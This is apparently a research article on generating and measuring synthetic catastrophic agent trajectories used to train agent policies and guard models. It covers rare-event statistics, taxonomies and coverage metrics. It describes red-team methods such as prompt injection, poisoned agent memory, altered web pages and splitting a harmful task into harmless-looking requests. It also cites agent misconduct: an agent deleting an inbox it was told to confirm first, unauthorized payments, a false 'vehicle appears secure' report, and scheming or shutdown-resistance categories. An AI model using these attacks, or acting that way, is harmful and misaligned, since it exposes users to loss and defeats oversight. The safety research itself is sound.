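# Measuring the realism, diversity and risk coverage of synthetic catastrophic examples for training AI agents

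## Synthetic catastrophic negatives and the four ways they are made

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a mailbox, a file system or a payment service, to carry out a task over many steps. At each step, the model reads everything that has happened so far, including earlier tool outputs, and produces an action, usually another tool call. Developers train agents on examples of good conduct to imitate and, in part, on examples of bad conduct to avoid. Examples of the worst conduct, such as wiping a company's files or sending its money to a thief, are scarce because an agent worth deploying almost never does such things, so developers create synthetic ones.

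The *policy* is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over the next action given everything that has happened so far. A *trajectory* is the full record of one run: the user's requests, the agent's reasoning and tool calls, the tools' replies and the final answer. A *reward* is a number that scores a run, and training makes the actions that earned higher rewards more likely. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a paper on testing tool-using agents, separately scores whether the agent completed the authorized task and whether it proposed or carried out a forbidden side effect. An agent can do both in the same run, so a single success score would hide some of the worst runs.

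A *negative* is an example of what not to do, and a *catastrophic negative* is a trajectory that contains a severe or irreversible harmful action. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) gives a usable definition of irreversibility. It calls a tool destructive if nobody can undo its effect, because the tool deletes data, reaches other people or moves money, and it requires the agent to propose such a call and wait for the user's confirmation. Severity has to be judged separately, since paying the right supplier is destructive in this sense but does no harm.

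### Why a policy rarely supplies its own catastrophes

Several reinforcement-learning methods have a model attempt the same task repeatedly, then raise the probability of the attempts that scored above the group's average and lower that of the others. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory project on agent safety, uses groups of eight. If a policy commits some catastrophic action in 1 run out of 100,000, the chance that a group of eight contains it is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁸, or about 1 in 12,500. The other groups have no catastrophic attempt to compare with the rest, so their rewards carry no direct information about the action.

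Even 100,000 runs may not produce a catastrophe. At the assumed rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance that they contain none is (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 37%. A clean record is also weak evidence that the rate is low. If n runs show no event, the 95% upper bound on the rate, p, solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n. For 100,000 clean runs, that bound is 3 in 100,000, three times the assumed rate.

Developers run into these limits even at very large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed past ChatGPT conversations through unreleased OpenAI models to forecast how often the models would misbehave. They warn that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of 1 million (the chance is about 10%). In its own account of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release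 by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI puts the lowest rate the method can practically measure at about 1 in 200,000 messages and says that rarer failures still call for red-teaming (deliberate attack). IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months and that no real conversation reached the highest severity level. If the count was 30 million, the 3/n rule puts the rate of such failures at no more than 1 in 10 million, provided the monitor missed nothing. The five months of monitoring also produced no confirmed training examples at that severity level.

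For some harms and some models, a developer can collect real examples by running the policy. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a benchmark of office agents in which 7–33% of runs contained unsafe actions. On a single test set, they also counted 94 cases in which an untrained 4-billion-parameter model deleted something or sent a message without confirmation. Real examples are scarce for severe harms and well-behaved policies, and they become scarcer as the policy improves. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

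An overall rate also hides a good deal of structure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work with the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one particular query produces the unwanted behaviour. The overall rate is the average of these chances over all the situations the agent meets, weighted by how often it meets them:

p = Σ D(h) · q(h)

Here D(h) is the frequency of situation h and q(h) is the chance of the harmful action in it. A rate of 1 in 100,000 could come from a policy that fails half the time in one situation out of 50,000 and never fails elsewhere, or from one with a tiny risk in every situation. Searching for bad situations works well in the first case but badly in the second. The second case is possible even for hostile queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found some that produced harmful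 outputs only after 10,000 or more samples.

Under the formula, a developer can get more negatives by looking for situations where q(h) is high or by swapping in a model for which it is higher. If neither works, someone can write the harmful action into the record.

### One bad payment, made four ways

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for €18,400. The agent reads the invoice, takes the bank details from it and calls a tool that looks up the account holder. The tool returns a name that is not the supplier's. A good agent would stop and ask the user, but in the catastrophic negative the agent sends the money.

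*Red-team elicitation* changes the agent's situation but not the agent itself. The developer picks a harmful outcome, builds a task in which it is possible, adds pressure to what the agent reads, runs the agent and keeps the runs in which the pressure worked. The pressure can be in the user's message or in a document or tool reply, where it is known as prompt injection. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes collecting compromised runs of both kinds and sorting them by the tool calls the agents executed. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) spreads the pressure over time by splitting a plainly harmful task into requests that each look harmless on their own.

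To produce the bad payment this way, a developer would keep the tools and the mismatched name unchanged and add a reason to overlook the mismatch, such as an invoice note about a new account or a user who insists that the matter is urgent. If the agent pays, it has made the decision itself. But the trajectory now contains an excuse for paying that was absent from the case without the addition, and a policy trained on it might learn to distrust invoice notes without learning to compare names.

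In *weaker-model sampling*, the developer gives the same task and tools to a less capable or less safety-trained model, runs it many times and keeps the harmful runs. For openly harmful tasks, *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* first used GPT-5.4 to rewrite harmful prompts from existing benchmarks into tasks an agent could carry out, with tools to match. It then used an "uncensored" Qwen3.5 model and Grok-4.2-Fast as the agents, because both were more likely to comply.

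That choice of models would not help much with the supplier example. The request to pay an invoice is innocent, so a model's willingness to obey bad requests hardly matters, and the developer needs one careless enough to skip over the name. A small model would probably do, since the one that sent and deleted things without asking in Kovalenko and Redchych's tests failed in much the same way. The developer doesn't have to invent any of the situation, but the mistake and any clumsy reasoning that led to it come from another model.

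*Trajectory editing* starts from an existing run and changes part of it. The clearest description comes from Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, whose data generator is called AuraGen. One model first writes a harmless user request and a plan of tool calls to fulfil it. A second model receives a risk category and one of four kinds of edit:

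- replace a single action with a harmful one;
- replace a run of consecutive actions;
- cut the plan off at some point and continue it towards a harmful end;
- insert a harmful detour but keep the original last action, so that the plan still appears to reach its goal.

A third model then scores the result from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria, including whether later steps still follow from earlier ones, and a filter keeps or discards it.

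In the supplier example, the simplest edit takes a run in which the agent stopped to ask and replaces the question with the payment call. Everything after that point must also be rewritten, since the payment tool must now return a confirmation and the final answer must report a payment. Huang and colleagues raise this difficulty: after one action is altered, the remaining steps may not fit any coherent plan. AuraGen's task is somewhat easier than editing a full trajectory because it edits plans, which have no tool replies to repair. A less obvious edit starts with an ordinary payment in which the names matched and changes only the name the tool returned. Every tool call would then be one the original agent really made, though any reasoning that noted the matching names would have to be removed.

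In *scripted simulation*, language models write the whole interaction. *AgentDoG* (2026), the predecessor of AgentDoG 1.5, first draws one entry from each of three lists: where a risk comes from, how the agent fails and what harm results. It also decides in advance whether the agent will fail or cope, and draws a set of candidate tools. A planning model turns this into a step-by-step outline that marks where the risk enters. Other models then write the user's request, the agent's turns and the tools' replies, and the agent follows the outline at the marked point. About 52% of what the pipeline generated passed automatic checks for broken structure, unparsable tool calls and labels that did not match the story. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used fewer steps to produce more than 20,000 trajectories, with a language model writing each complete interaction from a sampled environment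 and set of tools.

Here the supplier, the invoice, the wrong name and the agent's lapse would all come from the script. Such a case is cheap to produce and easy to request by category, and it puts no real account at risk. However, the failure has to be one somebody thought to list. *AgentDoG*'s list covers this one, since it includes acting without confirmation and failing to validate a tool's output. Invented detail is another drawback. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026), which deals with software-development agents, contrasts authentic but expensive runs in real environments with model-written runs that are cheap but prone to hallucination.

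Simulated tools alone do not make a trajectory scripted. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), one model invents the tools' replies while the agent under study picks its own actions, and the same set-up could be used for red-teaming or weaker-model sampling. *JANUS* (2026) is a borderline case that seems to count as scripted. One component calls the tools and another makes up the results, but the whole scenario is built from a chosen risk, and a reviewing model discards trajectories that do not match it.

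A developer with ten thousand such trajectories from any of these sources faces four questions. Which harms does the collection cover, and which are missing? Within one kind of harm, are there many different cases or one case with the names changed? How likely is the policy to take the harmful actions in the same situation? Would a person or a model shown one of the trajectories believe that it could have happened? A good result on one question does not guarantee a good result on another. For example, a careless small model may produce a believable payment to the wrong account that the policy would make less than once in a million runs.

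### Training a policy and training a guard

Most of the datasets that could be used to answer these questions were built to train or test a *guard model*, a separate model that reads a trajectory and judges whether it is safe. In *AgentDoG*, the guard receives the trajectory x and learns to give the correct label y by minimising −log π(y | x). Jiang and colleagues add reinforcement learning, with rewards for a well-formed answer, for consulting the right safety rule and for the right verdict. Neither guard learns to act, because the bad payment is part of its input and the correct output is the word "unsafe".

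A policy can output the bad payment, so training has to make that less likely when the wrong name comes back. A negative can help in several ways. The most direct is to lower the probability of the harmful action, though the effect depends on how probable the action was to begin with. Another is to supply a safe action at the same point for the policy to imitate. Negatives can also be used to train a guard, whose verdicts become the policy's reward.

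*AgentDoG 1.5* combines the last two methods. Its data engine produced 32,787 pairs of trajectories. The policy learned to imitate only the 28,705 safe versions that passed the guard's inspection, along with 50,000 ordinary tool-use examples. On AgentHarm, a test of willingness to carry out harmful tasks, the policy's harm score fell from 57 to 20. But on another benchmark, AgentDyn, the share of ordinary tasks it completed with no attack present fell from 49% to 6%. Training on the ordinary examples alone lowered that share to 25%, so the safety data account for only part of the loss. In a separate reinforcement-learning stage, the guard scored the policy's own runs for safety.

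Direct suppression has a weaker record so far. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models to avoid specific bad actions at the points where they occurred, but no version beat further training on only good examples in any held-out test. Many of their negatives were wasteful calls, not dangerous ones, so the result may not extend to catastrophes. *SafeBranch* (2026), which studies agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, reports that preference training on separate safe and unsafe runs left the agent close to its untrained baseline. The paper's explanation is that the two runs did not share a decision point, so the training signal did not focus on the choice that mattered.

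Evidence from guard datasets therefore applies only partly to training agents. Measurements of which harms a dataset contains, how much its cases vary and whether readers find them believable describe the trajectories themselves, so they hold whatever the developer trains next. The effect of distance from the policy, however, depends on what is being trained. A guard may have to judge many agents, so it can still learn from a mistake that one policy would never make, while the same mistake may teach that policy very little.

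Less precise data can also be enough for a guard. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 trajectories for testing guards, labels each trajectory as a whole and does not mark the step where it went wrong. It builds safe and unsafe versions from the same scenario, but some safe versions remove the risk altogether. In the supplier example, that would be a run in which the names match. Such a pair gives a guard a good contrast, but it does not show a policy what to do when the names differ. A guard can also learn from histories in which the harm has already happened. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* discarded these when preparing data for a policy, since no next action could prevent the harm. *ATBench* states that it tests the judging of finished trajectories and does not measure how often deployed agents misbehave. Even if a dataset produces an excellent guard, a separate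 experiment is needed to find out whether it would make an agent check the name before paying.

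## What it means to cover the risk categories

Checking which harms a collection of negatives contains requires a list of harms. Several research groups have published such lists, but they categorize harms so differently that the same collection can look complete on one list and badly lopsided on another.

### One payment, six filing systems

ATBench, the 1,000-trajectory benchmark for guards, uses three lists at once. Li, Luo and colleagues give every unsafe trajectory one label from each:

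- Risk source, or where the danger enters (8 categories): a malicious user instruction or jailbreak; direct prompt injection, hidden in an otherwise ordinary user message; indirect prompt injection, hidden in a web page or document; unreliable information; a tampered tool description; a malicious tool; corrupted tool output; and the agent's own failures, such as faulty reasoning.
- Failure mode, or what the agent does wrong (14 categories): an unconfirmed or over-privileged action; flawed planning or reasoning; incorrect tool parameters; choosing a malicious tool; using a sound tool in the wrong context; failing to validate tool output; insecure interaction, such as running untrusted code; departing from a procedure or failing to act; wasteful execution; harmful or offensive content; instructions for harmful or illegal activity; malicious code; unauthorized disclosure; and inaccurate, misleading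 or unverified information.
- Real-world harm (10 categories): privacy; financial; security and system integrity; physical and health; psychological; reputational; the information ecosystem and society; public services and resources; fairness and allocation; and functional harm, where the agent simply does its job badly.

*AgentDoG* argues for separate axes because, it says, flat lists mix causes with effects. These lists often treat prompt injection and unauthorized access as separate risks, although an injection can cause the unauthorized access. A trajectory containing both then fits two categories, and the counts depend on which one the labeller chooses.

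ATBench contains a case much like the supplier payment. A user asks the agent to send $150 to Acme Vendor Solutions, a lookup returns Global Payouts Inc as the account holder, and the agent pays. ATBench labels the source as corrupted tool output, the failure mode as failure to validate tool output, and the harm as financial. The €18,400 invoice would probably get a different source label, because annotators must choose the earliest factor that made the situation unsafe. The lookup tool returned the correct name in that case, so the earliest factor is the invoice with the wrong bank details. The source would then be unreliable information, or indirect prompt injection if the invoice also contained an instruction to ignore the mismatch. The failure mode is debatable too, because "unconfirmed action" fits a payment made without asking at least as well as "failure to validate" does.

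*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 behavioural benchmarks, meaning tests that run an agent and record what it does, and uses ten categories. The last column shows how many benchmarks have each category as a main focus.

| Category | What it includes | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct misuse | Carrying out a harmful task at the user's request | 4 |
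| Indirect prompt injection | Obeying instructions planted in web pages, emails or tool replies | 5 |
| Tool misuse and unsafe actions | Wrong recipients or accounts; irreversible steps without confirmation | 5 |
| Goal misalignment | Meeting a target by breaking an unstated rule | 4 |
| Multi-agent risks | Collusion; errors that spread from agent to agent | 9 |
| Memory and state | Poisoned memory; safety instructions lost from the agent's history | 7 |
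| Environment and ecosystem | Irreversible physical, financial or legal consequences; compromised plug-ins | 3 |
| Autonomy and control | Resisting shutdown, self-replication, scheming | 6 |
| Privacy | Stolen or carelessly exposed data | 6 |
| Robustness and reliability | Acting on invented facts; inconsistent behaviour | 0 |

Three older benchmarks sort their cases in other ways. AgentHarm has 11 categories of openly harmful requests, including fraud, cybercrime and disinformation. Agent-SafetyBench has 8 risk categories and a separate list of 10 failure modes, such as "ignoring implicit risks". R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognize danger in the record of a finished agent interaction, groups 27 risk scenarios under 5 kinds of application.

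*OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) sorts 356 tasks into eight categories: computer security compromise, data loss or corruption, privacy breach, unsafe code execution, financial loss, spreading malicious content, legal violations and harmful decision-making. It also varies which tools the agent has and whether the user, or a simulated colleague, means harm.

| Taxonomy | What it sorts by | Where the supplier payment goes |
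|---|---|---|
| ATBench | Source, failure and harm | Unreliable information; unconfirmed action or failure to validate; financial harm |
| Ten-category survey | Root cause | Tool misuse, or prompt injection if the invoice carries a planted instruction |
| AgentHarm | Type of harmful request | Nowhere, because the request is innocent |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Risk and failure mode | Probably "ignoring implicit risks", among the failure modes |
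| R-Judge | Application and scenario | With other risks from the same kind of application |
| OpenAgentSafety | Mostly the harm or the harmful act | Financial loss |

These differences affect which examples a developer looks for, so a coverage figure means little unless the developer also names the taxonomy. The ten-category list has no category for financial loss, so a collection could cover all ten categories without including a misdirected payment. A collection that covered all of AgentHarm's categories could still lack any case in which the user meant well. OpenAgentSafety's example of financial loss is an agent that authorizes embezzlement to protect a company's reputation, so a careless payment would fall in the same category as a deliberate crime.

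### Four ways to count

The loosest definition of coverage is the share of categories that appear at least once in a dataset. Each unsafe ATBench trajectory has a label on every axis, so just fourteen well-chosen trajectories could cover all 8 sources, all 14 failure modes and all 10 harms.

A stricter definition sets a minimum. If a taxonomy has K categories and category i holds nᵢ correctly labelled examples, then

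coverage at minimum m = (number of categories with nᵢ ≥ m) / K

For a test set, statistics can guide the choice of m. If a guard catches all m examples in a category, the 95% bound used for clean runs shows that its miss rate could still be as high as 26% when m is 10 and about 8% when m is 35. ATBench has roughly 35 unsafe trajectories per failure mode on average. There is no comparable formula for training, because the number of examples a policy needs depends on how much each one changes it. The developer has to find that number by experiment.

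Even with a minimum, one category can swamp the rest. Take 1,000 negatives in ten categories, with 910 in one and 10 in each of the others. At a minimum of ten, coverage is 100%. Entropy exposes the imbalance. If pᵢ is the share of examples in category i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and the effective number of categories is e^H

An even spread over ten categories gives an effective number of 10. The lopsided set gives H ≈ 0.50 and an effective number of about 1.6. The measure ignores the size of the dataset, so ten negatives, one in each category, also score 10. A developer should therefore use it together with a minimum number of examples. An even spread is also not always the goal. *AgentDoG* balances most categories in its training data but deliberately keeps some rare risk configurations rare.

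The strictest definition of coverage counts combinations of categories across axes. ATBench's axes give 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 combinations, so its 497 unsafe trajectories can fill at most 44% of them. An earlier release with 250 unsafe trajectories could fill at most 22%.

Repeats push the true figure below the ceiling. If a generator picked each label independently and with equal chances, 497 trajectories would be expected to fill

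1,120 × [1 − (1 − 1/1,120)⁴⁹⁷] ≈ 401 combinations

or 36%. If each combination needs five examples, the ceiling falls to 99 combinations, or 9%. Random draws would take about 8,500 unsafe trajectories on average to hit every combination once. That is out of reach for a benchmark that people check by hand, but not for a training corpus: the *AgentDoG* pipeline generated more than 100,000 trajectories, safe and unsafe.

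A set can be balanced on each axis and still cover few of the combinations. The fourteen-trajectory set has the maximum possible effective number of failure modes but fills only 1.25% of the combinations. Its financial harms might all come from corrupted tool output and none from a false invoice, and counting financial harms would not reveal this.

Some of the 1,120 combinations may be impossible, so coverage should probably be measured against a smaller total. It is hard to decide which ones to exclude because a combination can sound far-fetched and still be plausible. For example, ATBench has a case in which a tampered tool description leads to psychological harm. The description claimed that recipients of bulk messages had given implied consent, and the agent sent unsolicited messages to 15 people.

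The denominator also grows as researchers refine the taxonomy. *AgentDoG 1.5* extends the axes for two kinds of agent. For OpenClaw, a personal assistant that keeps its state between sessions, it adds five sources, five failure modes and one harm, which makes 13 × 19 × 11 = 2,717 combinations. For Codex, a coding agent, it adds two sources and two failure modes, which makes 1,600. The OpenClaw benchmark has 296 unsafe trajectories and can fill at most 11% of its combinations. The Codex benchmark has 250 and can fill at most 16%. The original 497 trajectories could fill at most 44% of the original combinations, but only 18% of OpenClaw's. Combination coverage is therefore comparable only between datasets that use the same version of a taxonomy.

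### Whether the labels can bear the counts

All of these measures depend on correct labels. To check their benchmark's labels, Li, Luo and colleagues had three graduate students with a background in agent safety independently label 50 unsafe trajectories using the full definitions. They compared the students' labels with the benchmark's final labels, not with each other's. On average, the students' labels matched the benchmark's 84.7% of the time for risk source, 84.7% for harm and 67.3% for failure mode. One student matched only 60% of the time on failure mode.

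Combination coverage depends on all three labels being right. If mistakes on the three axes were independent, the full combination would match in 0.847 × 0.673 × 0.847, or about 48% of cases. The figure would be 67% if the mistakes overlapped as much as possible, and 37% if they overlapped as little as possible. Even at 67%, a second person would put about a third of the trajectories in a different cell of the grid.

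The study also has only 50 trajectories, so the failure-mode figure could be off by about 13 percentage points in either direction. The sample averages three or four trajectories for each of the 14 failure modes, which is too few to show which categories people confuse.

In a separate audit, five of the benchmark's authors reviewed all 1,000 trajectories after automatic filters had checked the labels for consistency. They changed the safe or unsafe verdict on only 5, but they revised at least one other label on 129 of the 497 unsafe trajectories (26%). The 165 revised labels comprised 64 risk sources, 67 failure modes and 34 harms. If a developer trains on the output of a similar pipeline without a human audit, about a quarter of the unsafe trajectories will probably have at least one wrong label.

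The audit's reviewers may have been lenient. They changed 13% of the failure-mode labels, whereas the students, who chose their own labels, disagreed with the final ones 33% of the time. Reviewers who start from a proposed label seem to accept it in cases where someone choosing from scratch would pick another. Some of those cases may have two defensible labels, since the rules allow only one per axis even when several causes contribute.

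Wrong labels can make coverage look better than it is. Suppose a set of 10,000 negatives has no examples of a malicious tool, but 1% of its trajectories are mislabeled as having one. The category then appears to hold 100 examples and passes any minimum a developer is likely to set. Labeling errors distort the counts of rare categories most, because even a small share of the examples in large categories, if mislabeled as a rare one, can outnumber its real examples.

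Language models are not yet an obvious substitute for human labellers. On ATBench's unsafe trajectories, GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, chose the right risk source 34% of the time, the right failure mode 14% and the right harm 30%. *AgentDoG*'s trained guard did better, at 47%, 17% and 41%. Newer models may have improved, but the direction of the errors also matters. In one case where the agent chose a malicious tool, all four models that examined the trajectory classified it as unsafe, but none identified the specific failure. They chose broader categories instead, such as unconfirmed action. A developer who used such models to label unlabelled runs from red-teaming or weaker models would overcount the broad categories and could miss the specific ones.

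Coarser categories are one way to get more examples per combination. ATBench groups its 8 sources into 4 families and its 14 failure modes into 2, which leaves 4 × 2 × 10 = 80 combinations and about six unsafe trajectories for each. Merging categories can raise the rate of agreement but not lower it, since two people who chose the same fine label will still agree on the family. However, merging would also put the payment made without checking the name in the same failure family as a wasteful search.

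### Full categories with little in them

Even correct labels can give a flattering picture. In the ten-category survey, some benchmarks have more than one main focus, so the 40 benchmarks make 49 entries in the table. The effective number of categories for those entries is 8.6 out of 10, which suggests a well-balanced field. (The survey's first author made the initial assignments alone, with language models used to flag doubtful ones, so the counts rest largely on one person's reading.)

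Li, Fung and colleagues concluded that the number of benchmarks in a category overstates how thoroughly they test it. All nine multi-agent benchmarks run in sandboxes and give the agents a fixed set of tools. All six memory benchmarks test attacks planted in the agent's surroundings. None tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it condenses its own history to save space. The survey cites a real case of this, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's inbox despite an instruction to confirm before acting.

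The environment category is the most relevant to the supplier payment. Its definition includes irreversible damage to financial accounts, but its three benchmarks deal almost entirely with household hazards for robots. A developer who saw "environment: 3" could easily assume that the benchmarks tested for irreversible payments.

The survey also tested whether different benchmarks rank models in the same order. It ran or collected results for 12 models on four benchmarks: AgentHarm for misuse, AgentDojo and InjecAgent for prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench for breaking rules to reach a performance target. Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings, and is 1 when they are all identical and 0 when they show no overall agreement. For the 11 models with complete scores, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four unrelated rankings would give about 0.25 on average, so the benchmarks agreed no better than chance.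 Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Ten of the twelve models scored exactly zero on InjecAgent, so it barely ranks them, and the other three benchmarks cover three different risks. It would be surprising if refusing to help with fraud always went with resisting a planted instruction. The result still supports measuring coverage separately for each risk category, because good conduct in one category did not predict good conduct in another.

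GPT-5.4 fell for every injection in the AgentDojo sample and for none in the InjecAgent sample, although both benchmarks belong to the same risk category. This is only a hint, because it comes from one pair of benchmarks, with only 50 InjecAgent cases per model. If the pattern holds more widely, a thousand negatives of one type of injection might do little to protect an agent against another type, and the category would still look well covered. Diversity within a category therefore has to be measured separately.

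### The missing severity axis

None of ATBench's three axes records how bad the outcome was. The $150 transfer to the wrong company counts as financial harm, and so would the €18,400 payment or a transfer that emptied the company's account. Other cases in the benchmark also vary in severity. In one, classed as physical harm, a tool secretly changes a car's collision-avoidance setting and the agent reports that the vehicle appears secure. In another, classed as functional harm, an agent runs up fees of 2.5 per contact by verifying email addresses unnecessarily.

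A collection could therefore cover all ten harms in equal numbers, with perfect labels, and still contain no catastrophic negatives, because every example is as minor as a small loss or a rude message. It would score well on every measure above if it also varied the sources and failure modes. Such a collection could easily arise by accident, because a generator that receives only the words "financial harm" has no instruction about how large the loss should be.

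Li, Fung and colleagues found that only 2 of the 40 benchmarks weight failures by severity: ODCV-Bench and ToolEmu, which uses a language model to imitate tools. They argue that a benchmark gives little practical guidance if it treats an unnecessary notification as seriously as a $10,000 transfer to the wrong account.

The simplest repair is to grade each negative and count only those above a threshold:

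severe coverage = (number of harm categories with at least m examples of severity s or higher) / K

A dataset of 500 negatives spread evenly over ten harms, with 4% of them severe, has 20 severe examples, or two per harm on average. If a harm needs at least five examples to count as covered, ordinary coverage is 100%, but severe coverage is at most 40%, and it is zero if the severe examples are also spread evenly. Adding three severity grades to the full grid would triple it to 3,360 combinations, far more than most datasets could fill. Crossing severity with the ten harms alone gives 30 cells, which seems a reasonable place to start.

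Someone still has to grade the irreversibility and size of each harm. Irreversibility is easier to grade because Kovalenko and Redchych's definition depends mostly on what the tool does. Size is harder because losing €18,400 could close a small business but go unnoticed in a large one, so the record has to include enough about the victim to judge. ODCV-Bench gives some evidence that model judges can grade severity consistently. Four model judges score the severity of each run, and the benchmark counts the run as misaligned only if the median score is at least 3. The judges agreed well, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But all 40 scenarios involved agents that break rules under pressure to perform, and it may be much harder to compare different kinds of harm, such as a leaked medical record and a lost payment.

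## Which categories each source supplies and which it misses

When a collection lacks a category, the developer has to find a source that can fill it. One equation describes how all four sources fill categories:

nᵢ = aᵢ · yᵢ

Here aᵢ is the number of attempts to produce a negative in category i, yᵢ is the yield (the share of those attempts that produce a usable negative), and nᵢ is the number the developer keeps. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 attempts in each of two categories, with yields of 30% in the first and 1% in the second. This produces 300 negatives in the first category and 10 in the second. Producing 300 in the second would take 30,000 attempts.

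ATBench's three axes (where the danger enters, what the agent does wrong and what harm results) let us check every source for categories with low yields and categories with no attempts at all. Among the datasets compared here, only the scripted ones have ATBench labels. For the others, we have to infer these gaps mostly from how the datasets were made.

### Attacks fill the categories where attacks work

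Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, built a test set for guards by attacking a web agent. They used a language model to extract rules from policy documents, such as a rule in GitLab's handbook against deleting confidential data without authorization. They then wrote 960 instructions with some safety risk and attacked the agent to make it break at least one rule per instruction. They used two attacks: AgentPoison, which plants misleading examples in the agent's memory or knowledge base, and AdvWeb, which alters elements of the web pages the agent visits.

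The paper's text gives the number of unsafe trajectories in this test set, ShieldAgent-Bench, as 3,110, but the breakdown by website adds up to 1,555 unsafe and 1,555 safe ones. GitLab, a code-hosting site, supplies 450 of the unsafe trajectories (29%), and a maps site supplies 160 (10%). The breakdown does not show how many trajectories fall into each of the benchmark's seven risk categories. Both attacks must have produced some in every category, because Chen and colleagues report guards' accuracy on each category under each attack.

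The seven categories are based partly on what the attacks produced. Most describe what the agent did wrong, so they fit best on ATBench's failure-mode axis. The matches below are approximate.

| ShieldAgent-Bench category | Example | Closest ATBench failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Access restriction | Entering an area the user has no right to use | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action |
| Content restriction | Exposing private data | Unauthorized disclosure |
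| Hallucination | Reporting false information | Inaccurate or misleading information |
| Instruction adherence | Ignoring a limit the user set | Procedural deviation |
| Operational restriction | Skipping a required request for permission | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action |
| Typical error patterns | Repeating the same step endlessly | Wasteful execution |
| Long-term risks | Failing to log in until the account locks | Flawed planning |

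A benchmark that fills all seven of its own categories may therefore cover only about six of ATBench's 14 failure modes. The list has no category for choosing a malicious tool or writing malicious code, although individual trajectories might contain either. It also includes some minor failures, such as getting stuck in a loop, which breaks a rule but usually doesn't cause a catastrophe. The number of catastrophic negatives is thus probably well below 1,555.

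Coverage of risk sources looks even narrower. An altered web page fits ATBench's category of indirect prompt injection. Poisoned memory has no obvious place among the original eight sources, though it closely resembles one that *AgentDoG 1.5* added later. The dataset would therefore cover one or two of the eight. It would not include examples of an agent misreading a legitimate invoice.

In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) used red-teaming to train a guard for agents that operate phones, with a stricter test of whether an attack had worked. Their environment has 22 imitation apps and 10 real Android apps or system components. The software behind the apps records what each action changes. No real money or property is at stake, so an agent can complete a bank transfer or unlock a car.

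Several models divide the work of producing an attack:

1. A proposer reads manuals describing what each app does and how an agent could misuse it, then designs a user request, an attack and a target violation.
2. A second model sets up the necessary messages, files and accounts.
3. A planner gives the agent under attack a rough outline of the task.
4. The agent chooses its own taps and may ignore the outline.
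5. A verifier compares the recorded effects with what the user authorized.
6. Another model studies what worked and what failed, and adds strategies to a library that the proposer uses next time.

A trajectory counts as unsafe only if a recorded effect exceeds the user's authorization or breaks the safety policy. In one example, the user asks the agent to send $30 to Daniel. The agent selects the wrong recipient at step 6, enters the amount at step 7 and presses "Send" at step 8, which only opens a confirmation box. The violation occurs at step 9, when the agent confirms and the money is sent. By the same standard, a trajectory in which the agent typed the wrong bank details for the €18,400 supplier payment but never submitted them would not count as unsafe.

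The planner is there because agents without an outline don't carry out most attacks. Zhang and colleagues explain that these agents may not know how to use the apps, rather than be resisting the attacks. For example, an agent that can't find the payment screen can't send money to an attacker. Their results on GhostEI-Bench, a separate set of 110 attack tasks for phone agents, show the same problem. An agent running on Qwen3.8-27B fell fully for 13 attacks and partly for 12, but it also failed 37 tasks for reasons unrelated to the attack. GPT-6-Luna fell fully for only 2, so a developer red-teaming a similarly resistant policy would get about two completed harms from the 110 tasks.

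MobileGrail's apps cover harms that ShieldAgent-Bench's websites probably do not. The apps include medical records, home locks and a car, so an attack could cause physical harm. The environment also allows more sources of risk, including phishing pages, planted messages and users who ask for something prohibited, such as a harassing text. However, the published inventory sorts the apps by everyday use and does not count violations by type of harm.

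The strict test of success can miss harm in what the agent writes. Five of ATBench's 14 failure modes concern such text, including misleading advice and instructions for a crime. If the agent gives bad investment advice in its final answer, no app records a change, so the test would detect such failures mainly when the agent sends or posts the text. The test also counts some violations that are easy to undo, such as deleting a photo without permission when the photo is still in the trash.

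Reusing successful strategies could make the imbalance worse. Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time in one category and 10% in another. With equal numbers of attempts, the ratio of successes is 3 to 1. If the developer then divides each round's attempts in proportion to the last round's successes, the ratio becomes 9 to 1 in the second round and 27 to 1 in the third. MobileGrail's library also includes lessons from failed attacks, which may limit this effect. Still, anyone using such a loop should set a fixed number of attempts per category rather than base it on past successes.

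### Weaker models supply their own mistakes

In weaker-model sampling, the developer chooses the tasks but does not control how the model fails, so the supply of each kind of failure depends heavily on the model used. If one model commits a certain failure in 1% of runs and another in 50%, collecting 1,000 examples would take about 100,000 runs of the first or about 2,000 of the second.

A more capable model can fall for more attacks than a less capable one. In the GhostEI-Bench results that Zhang and colleagues quote, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 55 of the 110 tasks and fell fully for 27 attacks, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed 42 tasks and fell fully for 12 attacks. A developer looking for negative examples should therefore measure how often a model misbehaves as an agent, rather than assume that a small or old model will misbehave most.

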